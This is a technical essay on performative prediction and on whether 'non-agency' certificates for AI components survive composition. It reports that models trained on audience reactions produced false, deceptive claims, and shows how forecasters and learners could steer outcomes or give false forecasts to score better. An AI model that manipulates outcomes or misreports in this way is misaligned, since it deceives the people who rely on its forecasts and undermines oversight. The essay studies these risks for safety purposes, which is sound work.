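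### A forecast that changes its own odds

A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative* because they affect what they predict. They distinguish two senses in which a model can be best. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. A *performatively stable* model is the most accurate one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it. When the model is a single probability, a *stable forecast* is one that remains correct after its publication has affected the outcome.

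Suppose a local newspaper publishes the probability *f* that the shops will run out of bottled water before a storm. Readers who expect a shortage stock up, so the true probability becomes

*p* = 0.2 + 0.4*f*.

This example is not from the paper, but Perdomo and colleagues analyse a biased coin similarly. The only stable forecast is 1/3, the solution to *f* = 0.2 + 0.4*f*. The expected squared error of any forecast is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*f*² when we substitute *p* = 0.2 + 0.4*f*.

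| Forecast | True probability after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

A forecast of 0 has the lowest error, although it is false because the shops still run out a fifth of the time. The error is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the event's own unpredictability, and (*p* − *f*)², which comes from the forecast being wrong. These terms are 0.222 and 0 for a forecast of 1/3, and 0.160 and 0.040 for a forecast of 0. The false forecast raises the second term by 0.040 but lowers the first by 0.062, because it keeps readers calm, which makes shortages rarer and so easier to predict.

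Whether anything steers the town depends on how people use the forecast errors. In retraining, the newspaper watches many storms under one forecast, then sets the next forecast to the frequency of shortages it saw. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on, approaching 1/3. In selection by score, a chain of newspapers tries a different forecast in each of many similar towns and keeps the one with the lowest average error, which is 0.

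Nobody at the chain asked for fewer shortages, and the same procedure can also cause more of them. If the true probability of a shortage were 0.4 + 0.4*f*, the procedure would pick a forecast of 1, and the shops would run out 80% of the time, compared with 67% under the stable forecast.

The causal definition of agency does not by itself distinguish these procedures. Both respond to a change in the forecast's influence, since both would end at a forecast of 0.2 if readers began to ignore the newspaper. They differ in whether they sacrifice accuracy on current data to make later data easier to predict. When the forecast is 0 and shortages occur 20% of the time, retraining moves the forecast to 0.2, while selection by score keeps it at 0.

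### Where retraining ends up

Each round of retraining in the example leaves the forecast 0.4 times as far from 1/3 as it was before. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε be the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss, and β the fastest that its slope can change as the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

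ε < γ/β.

For squared error on a single probability, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1, and here ε is 0.4.

Without this condition, retraining may never settle. If a warning brought in extra supplies, so that the probability of a shortage was 1 − *f*, retraining would move the forecast from 0.2 to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues give a case with no stable forecast, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Such swings could do damage, but they don't favour one outcome over the other.

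Retraining does not always reach an error as low as selection does. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions have little influence. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the model with the highest error available. This happens in the shortage example if the probability of a shortage is 0.1 + 0.8*f*. Retraining then ends at a forecast of 0.5, where the expected error is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected error, and for forecasts of 0 and 1 it is 0.10. A process that rewarded forecasts for their consequences would be unlikely to settle on 0.5.

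Retraining can still do harm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The paper's formula for how readers react has three stable forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If we apply retraining, any first forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and any above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A newspaper that started at 0.65 would leave the bank with a 90% chance of a run, and its final forecast would be perfectly accurate.

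*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that deployers usually want the optimal model but accept a stable one because it is easier to find and certify. Someone certifying non-agency should prefer the stable model, because the search for the optimal one rewards steering.

### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *proper* if, when the forecast cannot affect the event, the forecaster expects an honest forecast to score at least as well as any other. Squared error gives a proper rule, and so does the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which developers use to train language models. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can give experts an incentive to manipulate the world when forecasts affect events.

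Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem can arise under every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only honesty earns the top score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For each such rule, they construct a situation where exactly one forecast is stable but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that expresses any uncertainty is almost never stable. Switching rules may narrow the gap between the forecast and the true probability. In the shortage example, the best forecast under the logarithmic rule is about 0.18, and the shops then run out about 27% of the time.

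For squared error, they prove that the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most the forecast's influence on the event multiplied by its distance from 50%. A forecast of 0 in the shortage example is wrong by exactly that limit, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true probabilities averaged 0.100.

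For two outcomes, some proper scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are hardly practical, because they make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. Even a rule that rewards only correct forecasts may reward some more than others. Under squared error, the bank run's stable forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24, while the other two stable forecasts each have 0.09, so a forecaster that could choose among them would avoid 0.6.

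*Conditional forecasts and a false alarm*

Making a separate forecast for each way people might respond removes part of the difficulty. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge in Covid-19 cases exceeds 1/2. If distancing always prevents a surge and its absence always allows one, any single forecast is wrong. Two conditional forecasts, of a surge without distancing and no surge with it, are right whatever the officials do.

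Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still fail for such pairs. In a variant of their example, with invented numbers, the chance of a surge is 50% with distancing and 95% without, and the officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, they choose distancing, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely says that a surge is certain with distancing, the officials do nothing. Its accurate forecast of 95% for doing nothing then has an expected squared error of only 0.0475, and nobody finds out what distancing would have done. The same false forecast would mislead a short wrapper that picks the action with the best forecast.

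Boeken and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, scoring a forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the probability it brought about. In the shortage example, this means scoring only (*p* − *f*)² and ignoring the part of the error that comes from unpredictability. Selection by this score would choose 1/3. In the bank example, all three stable forecasts would tie, so the score wouldn't reward a forecaster for making banks more predictable. But *p* is unknown and must be estimated. With two independent storms under the same forecast, and *y* equal to 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise, the product (*f* − *y*₁)(*f* − *y*₂) averages to (*p* − *f*)². This method doesn't work for a bank that can fail only once, because it needs two independent outcomes under the same forecast.

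*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more predictors compete, and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. Making an event easier to predict then helps all the predictors equally, so none gains by doing it. The paper proves that predictors in such a zero-sum competition have no incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes, and that only zero-sum competitions achieve this. In its toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes even where the environment encouraged it.

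### Learners that should not look ahead

These results describe the behaviour a process would reward, but a learner may never find that behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built two very small environments to test whether learners would exploit changes they caused in their own data. The environments are now dated, but they separate the relevant factors unusually well.

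In one environment, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for each is 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable on the next step, which reduces future errors. In the other environment, the learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the learner should defect.

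Ordinary learning algorithms almost never exploited the future benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They left the measure of performance unchanged, but large populations now often sacrificed current performance for future performance, especially when replacements were frequent. This small-scale selection by score revealed an incentive that the same learners had ignored without it.

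In further tests by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training had the effect even when it replaced learners after every step, so a longer view of the future cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that the training also exploited a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a higher reward, although its present choice did not cause the increase. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, made a similar mistake without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards.

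A certifier therefore needs to do more than confirm that there is no outer loop and that the objective counts only immediate reward. If a learner generates its own data, its present choices may get credit for the effects of its earlier ones.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's investment went to another learner. This reduced undesired behaviour to near the ordinary level in both small environments, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. It did not work in their simulation of a news site, where some drift was inevitable because showing an article made users more interested in its topic and changed who kept using the site. Selecting recommenders by accuracy made users' interests change faster and further, but only once the recommenders were more than 60% accurate.

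### Language models and their audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded two larger open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters each, for the effects of their writing. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. Training reinforced whichever version the majority preferred. In a variant, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

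They then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o look for false or harmful content. These are some of the results for the variant with comments:

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
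| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The first row shows El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation. Most of their other measures also got worse, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Llama's posts, however, became more popular and less often false. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience.

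These results suggest that rewarding a model for how its words affect people can produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence that the trained models pursue sales, because a learned habit of exaggerating would produce the same figures. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing what buyers respond to and checking whether the frozen model adjusts.

Feedback can also make a predictor less accurate even when it does not reward steering. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies a language model that lists the possible outcomes of an action, such as a push, and gives each a probability. Other software carries out the action if the predicted hazard is below a fixed threshold. At first, the model's hazard forecasts were off by only 2.4 percentage points in unfamiliar layouts. Further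 training on a truthful judge's comparisons between pairs of answers moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that could not occur, while other training methods moved at most 1.4.

The new training also inflated the hazard forecasts. The paper traces this distortion to the method of learning from comparisons between answers. The training rewarded answers for winning those comparisons, regardless of what the pushes led to, but an observer might mistake the inflated forecasts for timidity or even a desire to prevent pushes. A certifier therefore needs to know how the feedback works to tell whether behaviour that looks like a new goal is actually a statistical mistake.

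Some feedback loops need no training. Pan and others (2024) had language models refine their outputs using feedback from the world. For example, a program wrapped around a model might post a message, count the replies and prompt the model for a version that gets more. The model's weights never change, so its training records would contain nothing about replies, even though the system now selects for whatever produces them.

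### One model, two wrappers

A recent test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows how much the wrapper can matter when the weights stay the same. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with one wrapper and, on the same day, 99.9% with another. (ARC Prize calls the wrappers harnesses.)

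The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so a fairer comparison holds that setting fixed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
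|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Two months earlier, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. Differences between harnesses also confused comparisons between models. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

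The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for a certifier. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort with the Standard harness would have seen a score of 17.5% and might have concluded that it was poor at pursuing goals. With better memory, the same weights scored 98.0%. A component's surroundings can therefore greatly change how well it achieves a goal.

But the experiment did not turn a non-agent into an agent. Under both wrappers, the model acted, saw the result and acted again, and the games supplied the goals. It could explore and plan even with the weaker memory. To learn whether a loop creates goal-directed behaviour, researchers would have to start with a predictor that shows none and vary only what the loop rewards, as Krueger and colleagues did with much simpler learners. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have closed-ended goals and deterministic rules, and says it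 is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### Which loops reward consequences

The feedback loops in these studies differ most in whether an output does better because of its effects. The classification below draws on the calculations and experiments above.

| Loop | Does it reward consequences? | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a forecast on observed outcomes | No | A stable forecast, or swings that never settle |
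| Training on a judge's comparisons of accuracy | No, if the judge ignores the answers' effects | Better forecasts, or systematic errors |
| Preserving a model's notes and reasoning between steps | No | Better pursuit of any goal the system already has |
| Learning from immediate rewards for one's own actions | Not by design, but sometimes in effect | Depends on the algorithm |
| Selecting versions by their score after deployment | Yes | Steering toward predictable events |
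| Training on an audience's choices | Yes | Persuasion, sometimes by false claims |
| Revising outputs until they get better results | Yes | Pursuit of whatever the wrapper measures |

Bengio and colleagues draw the line for Scientist AI in nearly the same place. Consequence-invariance rules out the newspaper chain's way of choosing forecasts, but it allows developers to add observed outcomes to the dataset and retrain. In the shortage example, the Predictor would report 0.2 + 0.4*f* for any published *f*, and the wrapper would publish 1/3. If no forecast would come true, the wrapper may publish one that comes as close as possible.

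This rule governs the developer, but customers can also create a selection loop by comparing suppliers. Suppose one supplier always forecasts 1/3 for shortages and another always forecasts 0, each in its own set of towns. A customer who compares the suppliers' squared errors will eventually prefer the false forecasts. This selection effect is weak here, because with independent storms it takes about 1,500 forecasts from each supplier before the expected gap in squared error is twice its standard error. A customer who checks whether the forecasts come true will detect the false ones much sooner, since the chance of no shortages in 20 storms is only about 1% in the towns where the forecast is 0.

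Checking forecasts for accuracy does not help when several different forecasts would each prove accurate if issued. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.1 if the forecast is 0.1, and with probability 0.7 if the forecast is 0.7. Through retraining, one honest supplier has settled on the first forecast and another on the second. Their expected squared errors are 0.09 and 0.21. Customers who buy the more accurate product will spread the 0.1 forecast and the low event rate it produces, even though neither supplier has ever rewarded a predictor for its consequences.

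## Which guarantees survive connection to unknown systems

A supplier can't foresee every loop its customers will build, and some of those loops will reward consequences. A few engineers in other fields have solved this problem for certain properties. They can check a part on its own and know that the property will still hold when the part is connected to equipment they have never seen. To judge whether non-agency could be such a property, we need to know why these guarantees work.

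### Energy that adds up

Control engineers call a system *passive* if it can never give out more energy than it has received plus what it had stored at the start. Springs and flywheels are passive, but a motor plugged into the mains is not if we count only the energy that passes through its shaft.

Let *u* be a system's input and *y* its output, chosen so that their product is the power flowing in. For a mechanical part, *u* might be a force and *y* a velocity. Borja and Ortega (2026), in *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, define a system as passive if there is some function *S* of its internal state, never negative, that satisfies

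*S*(*t*) ≤ *S*(0) + ∫ *u* *y* d*τ*,

where the integral runs from time 0 to *t*. In a physical system, *S* is usually the stored energy.

Now suppose a robot hand (part 1) holds an object (part 2). The object moves with the hand, so its input is the hand's velocity, *y*₁. The object pushes back with force *y*₂, so the hand feels any outside force *r* minus *y*₂. The connection is therefore

*u*₁ = *r* − *y*₂ and *u*₂ = *y*₁.

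The total power supplied to the two parts is

*u*₁*y*₁ + *u*₂*y*₂ = (*r* − *y*₂)*y*₁ + *y*₁*y*₂ = *r* *y*₁.

For example, if *r* is 5, *y*₁ is 2 and *y*₂ is 3, the hand receives (5 − 3) × 2 = 4 units of power and the object receives 2 × 3 = 6. The total is 10, the power the outside force supplies (5 × 2). The two terms containing *y*₂ cancel because the connection creates no energy. If we add the inequalities for the two parts, *S*₁ + *S*₂ can grow by at most the integral of *r* *y*₁. The connected system is therefore passive too, and anyone can connect a third passive part to it in the same way. *Dissipativity properties of a class of nonlinear time-delay systems via Bessel-Legendre inequalities* (2026) uses the same wiring and proof for nonlinear parts that react with a delay.

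The proof assumes nothing about the second part except that it is passive, but it does depend on how the parts are connected. Hogan points out in the lecture notes *Interaction Stability* that feedback and parallel connections balance the power in this way, whereas a cascade, in which one part's output becomes the next part's input, does not. *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems* explains that a cascade loses passivity because the lags of its parts add. Suppose each of two parts delays a steady oscillation by 80 degrees of its cycle. The average power flowing into one part is proportional to the cosine of its lag, which is 0.17. For the two in cascade, the lag is 160 degrees and the cosine is −0.94, so by this measure energy flows out.

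Larger networks have a similar restriction. In *Modeling of Physical Network Systems* (2015), adding up the parts' stored energies gives a guarantee for the whole network if the connections into and out of each part balance. If they don't, the guarantee may fail, although rescaling the outputs can restore it.

### Robots that touch unknown objects

Passivity matters to robot designers because a robot that works perfectly by itself may become unstable when it touches something. Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, give the example of a robot of mass *m* whose controller pushes harder the longer an error in its position lasts. The strength of that response, *K*ᵢ, must stay below a limit for the robot to be stable:

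*K*ᵢ < *bK*ₚ / *m*,

where *b* is the friction and *K*ₚ is how hard the controller pushes per unit of current error. When the robot grips an object of mass *m*ₑ, the limit falls to *bK*ₚ / (*m* + *m*ₑ). A cautious designer might set *K*ᵢ to half of the original limit. The robot would then pass every test on its own, but would become unstable when it gripped any object heavier than itself. The object is only a lump of metal and has no power source.

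Hogan and Buerger observe that this problem is easy to miss because most robots weigh far more than anything they lift. It matters more in space or under water, where a robot may move very heavy objects without supporting their weight. In their second example, a robot that is stable on its own becomes unstable when it presses against a stiff spring. Using their figures, and taking time in seconds, its oscillations grow about 7.6-fold every second.

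A designer who can't know which objects a robot will touch can still make the robot passive. For linear robots with one input and one output, there is no alternative, because if such a robot is not passive, some passive object will make it unstable. Colgate and Hogan (1988) proved this in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, according to Khong and van der Schaft (2017) in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*. Khong and van der Schaft extend the result to a wider class of robots and to nonlinear objects. They show that the robot must be passive with a margin, losing some energy whenever its output is not zero.

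This is close to an ideal certificate. In the notation used earlier, K is the class of systems containing passive objects, F is stability, and the theorem identifies the property the component needs. But K is much smaller than the class of everything the robot might touch, because it excludes motors, other robots, and people who push at the wrong moment. K is still useful because an object with no power source can't supply energy indefinitely, so a certifier can usually recognise members of K without studying them.

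An equivalent restriction for AI would limit a component to non-agentic surroundings. That would exclude most customers, because people are agents.

Hogan and Buerger also explain that a designer should try to certify the relation between a robot's motion and the force at its hand. The motion and the force each depend on the object the robot touches, so nobody can predict either from the robot alone. The relation between them is a property of the robot, whatever the object. Similarly, the answer a fixed predictor would give to each question is a property of the predictor, but the consequences of that answer are not.

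### Guarantees for any protocol

Some cryptographic guarantees hold in much more hostile surroundings. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, for example to sign a contract or agree on a secret key. Many protocols that are secure alone become insecure when an attacker can pass messages between them and other protocols. *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000) defined a stronger kind of security that holds whatever other protocols run at the same time in the same system. A later version, *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2013), describes the guarantee as holding "in any context".

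The definition compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party who collects everyone's inputs and hands back the correct outputs. An outside program chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if no efficient outside program can tell whether it is dealing with the real protocol or with the trusted party. (In the second case, another program, called a simulator, imitates what the attacker would have seen.)

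The guarantee holds in larger systems almost by definition. If a bank's software behaved noticeably differently with the real protocol than with the trusted party, it could serve as an outside program that tells the two apart, and the definition rules out any such program. The definition covers every efficient program, so the certifier doesn't need to see the bank's software.

Some tasks can't meet this standard without help. One is commitment, the digital version of sealing a note in an envelope and opening it later. In 2001, Ran Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties can't do this in a universally composable way using only messages between themselves. Roughly, the simulator has to work out the note's contents from the messages alone, so that it can give them to the trusted party. If the simulator could do that, a dishonest recipient could run the same program and read the note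 early.

A trusted setup solves this problem. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) assumes that everyone shares a random-looking string from a source they all trust. In the imaginary version, the simulator chooses the string, so it can keep a secret key to it that real participants don't have. *New Notions of Security* (Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) avoids the trusted string, but only by changing the definition of security.

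The cryptographers' K therefore has conditions too. The other programs must lack the computing power to break the underlying codes, and for some tasks someone must supply a string that everyone trusts. Under the original definition, no improvement to the protocol itself would remove the need for that help.

### Two secure systems that leak together

In a well-known computer security result from the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that a sensible guarantee can fail when systems are connected. Two systems can each keep their secrets when alone but leak them once connected. A simplified version of his construction follows.

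Machine A has received either zero or one confidential message from its owner, and that number, *s*, is the secret. To protect it, the machine tosses a coin to decide whether to send one dummy message over a confidential link. At the end of the day, it publicly announces whether the total number of confidential messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Because of the coin toss, "odd" and "even" are equally likely whatever *s* is, so the public learns nothing about *s*.

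Machine B similarly receives confidential messages over its own link, tosses a coin to decide whether to send a dummy message back, and announces whether the total number of messages it received and sent is odd or even. The public learns nothing from this announcement about how many messages B received.

When the two links are connected, with A sending *k* dummies and B sending *j*, A's total is *s* + *k* + *j* and B's total is *k* + *j*.

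| Secret *s* | A's dummies *k* | B's dummies *j* | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | even | even |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | odd | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | even | odd |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd | even |

The announcements match when the secret is 0 and differ when it is 1, so anyone who hears both learns the secret. Neither machine has malfunctioned, and each announcement is still perfectly random by itself. But both announcements now contain the same randomness, so comparing them removes it.

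McCullough also proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that does survive this kind of connection. So the failure of one definition doesn't prove that every definition will fail. Someone who wants to certify non-agency could similarly look for a stricter definition that useful components can still meet.

### A loop that neither part contains

*Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) gives a general description of such failures. It considers systems that can be joined, and an observation that extracts some feature of a system and hides the rest. A *generative effect* occurs when combining the observations of the parts doesn't give the observation of the joined system.

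*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), an introduction to applied category theory, gives an example about disease. One local authority knows that an infected person is in contact with a second person, and another knows that the second person is in contact with a vulnerable third person. Each authority correctly answers no when asked whether its own records connect the infected person to the vulnerable one, but if they pool their records before answering, they find the connection.

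A similar example, not from either source, uses directed arrows and is more closely related to agency. The observation Φ is 1 if a system contains a closed path from an action to an observation and back to the action, and 0 otherwise.

| System | Arrows | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| A, the component | observation → action | 0 |
| B, the surroundings | action → world, world → observation | 0 |
| A ∨ B, the two joined | all three | 1 |

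The component turns what it reads into an action, and the surroundings turn an action into something new to read. Neither contains a loop, but together they do. In this example and in Fong and Spivak's, the general relationship is

Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B).

On the left, ∨ means "or", so the result is 1 if either part has a loop. On the right, A ∨ B is the system that contains the arrows of both. The inequality holds because joining systems never removes arrows, so a loop in one part remains in the whole. A generative effect is a case where the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. A certifier who finds a loop in a component therefore knows that any system containing the whole component has one, but finding no loop in the component does not show whether the system has one.

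Agency may not satisfy even this inequality, because a new connection can also remove agency. Suppose a controller learns to run a heater to keep a room warm, and somebody adds a second device that exactly cancels any heat the heater produces. The controller can no longer affect the temperature, so under the causal test it is no longer an agent pursuing a warm room. A verdict of "agent" therefore doesn't always hold in a larger system either.

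Adam and Dahleh emphasise that generative effects depend on what one chooses to observe. If we observe everything about each part, we can always work out the whole, and if we observe nothing, there is nothing to get wrong. In another of their examples, each point in a network turns black once enough of its neighbours have. Joining two networks means keeping the lower threshold at each point. Suppose three points in a row each need one black neighbour in the first network, so that all of them stay white. In the second network, the left point turns black by itself and the other two each need three black neighbours, which they don't have. When we join these networks, the left point turns black, then the middle one, then the right one. (The thresholds are invented.)

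Someone who observed only the final colours of the first network would have seen nothing happen, and would have missed the low thresholds that let the change spread. The companion paper *On the Mathematical Structure of Cascade Effects and Emergent Phenomena* (2019) attributes such effects either to concealed mechanisms or to forgotten characteristics of the systems.

To remedy this, the certifier could record more about each component, such as which of its inputs can affect which of its outputs. The customer could then combine this with the same information about the surrounding system to find every loop. But for a predictor, the record would only show that its answers depend on what it reads, which is true of every useful predictor. Adam and Dahleh make a similar point about contagion and cascading failures. They expect any concrete property that survives connection to be too weak to explain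 such effects, so they instead develop mathematics to recover the missing information.

### What categorical systems theory has proved

*Categorical systems theory* uses category theory, a branch of mathematics suited to describing how parts fit together, to study machines and other systems that change over time. Each system has an interface, which lists what it can send and receive. Wiring diagrams specify how to connect interfaces, and the theory guarantees that the result is another system of the same kind. It also guarantees that connecting three machines in a given arrangement produces the same system whichever two we connect first.

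Some researchers have tried to extend this to agents. *Compositional Active Inference* (Smithe, 2021) uses active inference, a theory in which a living thing perceives and acts in ways that bring its predictions and sensations closer together. The paper describes how to build the internal model of a connected system from the models of its parts. It also gives each part a loss, which measures how badly that part is doing, and defines the loss of the whole as the sum of the parts' losses.

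Like stored energy, the parts' losses add up. But each part's loss depends on its context, including the data the other parts send it, so a supplier can't calculate it in advance for an unknown customer. Passivity avoids this problem because each part's inequality holds for every input.

Smithe's examples also show why it may be hard to separate prediction from goals. Suppose a system senses the temperature and has a strong prior belief that the temperature will be comfortable. If the system can move, it can make its sensations match that belief by going somewhere comfortable. In this theory, giving a system a strong prior belief is how one gives it a preference. A certifier who examined the system before anyone connected it to wheels might reasonably describe the belief as a prediction.

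Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, proposes writing an agent's goals as formal statements so that software could help check its plans. Whether a system satisfies such a statement may depend on what the system is connected to. Smithe presents the paper as an announcement of work in progress and a step towards safe agents. The paper contains no theorem that a non-agent remains a non-agent when connected to other systems. He also notes that some systems with a combined interface can't be split into a separate system for each part of the interface, so one can't always trace the behaviour of the whole back to independent parts.

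Categorical systems theory therefore provides a precise language for stating a certificate, but it hasn't yet produced one. The closest published result is probably the theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues, but the supplier of a single component can't guarantee its conditions alone.

### Testing the candidates

Passivity survives connection because the system's stored energy is the sum of its components' stored energy, and the permitted connections create no energy. Universal composability survives because its definition already covers every permitted system. In general, a certificate needs either a quantity that combines in a known way or a property that every permitted connection preserves. The tests below, which are not from the literature, apply this standard to possible versions of non-agency.

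**Absence of loops.** A component without internal loops can easily become part of a larger one. No loop can form if every connection runs from earlier parts to later ones. This wiring is almost the opposite of what suits passivity, which survives feedback but not a cascade. Requiring it would severely limit most AI products, because a user who reads an answer and asks a follow-up question has already closed a loop.

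The presence of a feedback loop is also a poor test of agency. Retraining a forecasting model on outcomes creates a loop, but the training need not reward the model for any consequence of its forecasts. A program with no loop from its actions back to its inputs could still do a lot of harm by reading one description of the world, working out a long plan and carrying it out.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines agency as authority to change how a system makes decisions while it is running. The paper arranges an AI system's abilities to do this, such as adjusting its own settings, switching between strategies, rearranging its tools or revising its goals, in five levels. It places a system that always follows one fixed rule at the lowest level and classifies it as non-agentic, even if it works without human help.

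A supplier can keep a component's own rule fixed, for example by freezing its weights, but the level of the whole system depends on how the wrapper uses the outputs. If a frozen predictor's forecast decides which of three strategies a robot follows, the system is at the third level. If the wrapper uses the same forecast to revise the robot's goal, the system is at the fifth. Eslami and Yu report a similar difficulty with stability. Engineers have standard certificates for slow adaptation, infrequent switching and gradual reorganisation, but each covers only one mechanism, and the interaction between mechanisms can make the system unstable.

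**Symmetry under relabelling.** The consequence-invariance that Bengio and colleagues require of training suggests a more promising candidate, symmetry of the predictor itself. Suppose that swapping left and right in a predictor's questions just swaps left and right in its answers. Suppose also that the surrounding system has the same symmetry, so that swapping the answers it receives swaps what it does with them. Then the connected system is symmetric too and can't favour left over right. This property survives connection, in a cascade or in a loop with a random element, as long as both parts have it.

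The symmetry guarantee fails as a general certificate because most useful surroundings don't have the symmetry. A delivery company, for example, wants its vans to go to particular addresses, so its system can't treat all addresses alike. The guarantee also covers only the symmetries that all the parts share. A ring of 12 positions has 12 rotations, counting the one that moves nothing. If a wrapper treats one position differently from the rest, only the rotation that moves nothing leaves the wrapper unchanged. Every component is invariant under that rotation, so requiring this invariance rules nothing out.

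Symmetry can show which part of a system set the target of its steering, but not which part does the steering. If the whole system favours left and the predictor treats left and right symmetrically, some other part must have broken the symmetry. The steering could still come from the predictor, because a wrapper that shifts the questions can redirect a pull that the predictor already has.

**A measured degree of goal-directedness.** A customer can't limit a system's score by adding up the scores of its parts, at least with the measure devised by MacDermott and colleagues. In the example of the mouse on dry ground, with the cheese equally often on each side, the predictor alone can't affect where the mouse goes, so it scores 0 for reaching the cheese. The one-line wrapper, if it receives random numbers, makes random moves and also scores 0. Together they go to the cheese every time and score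 0.69.

Two components that each score 0 can form a system with a high score, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose one controller always moves a mouse to the cheese and another always moves it away. Each scores 0.69 for its own goal. If a coin toss decides which controller moves the mouse in each round, the mouse reaches the cheese half of the time, and the system scores 0 for both goals.

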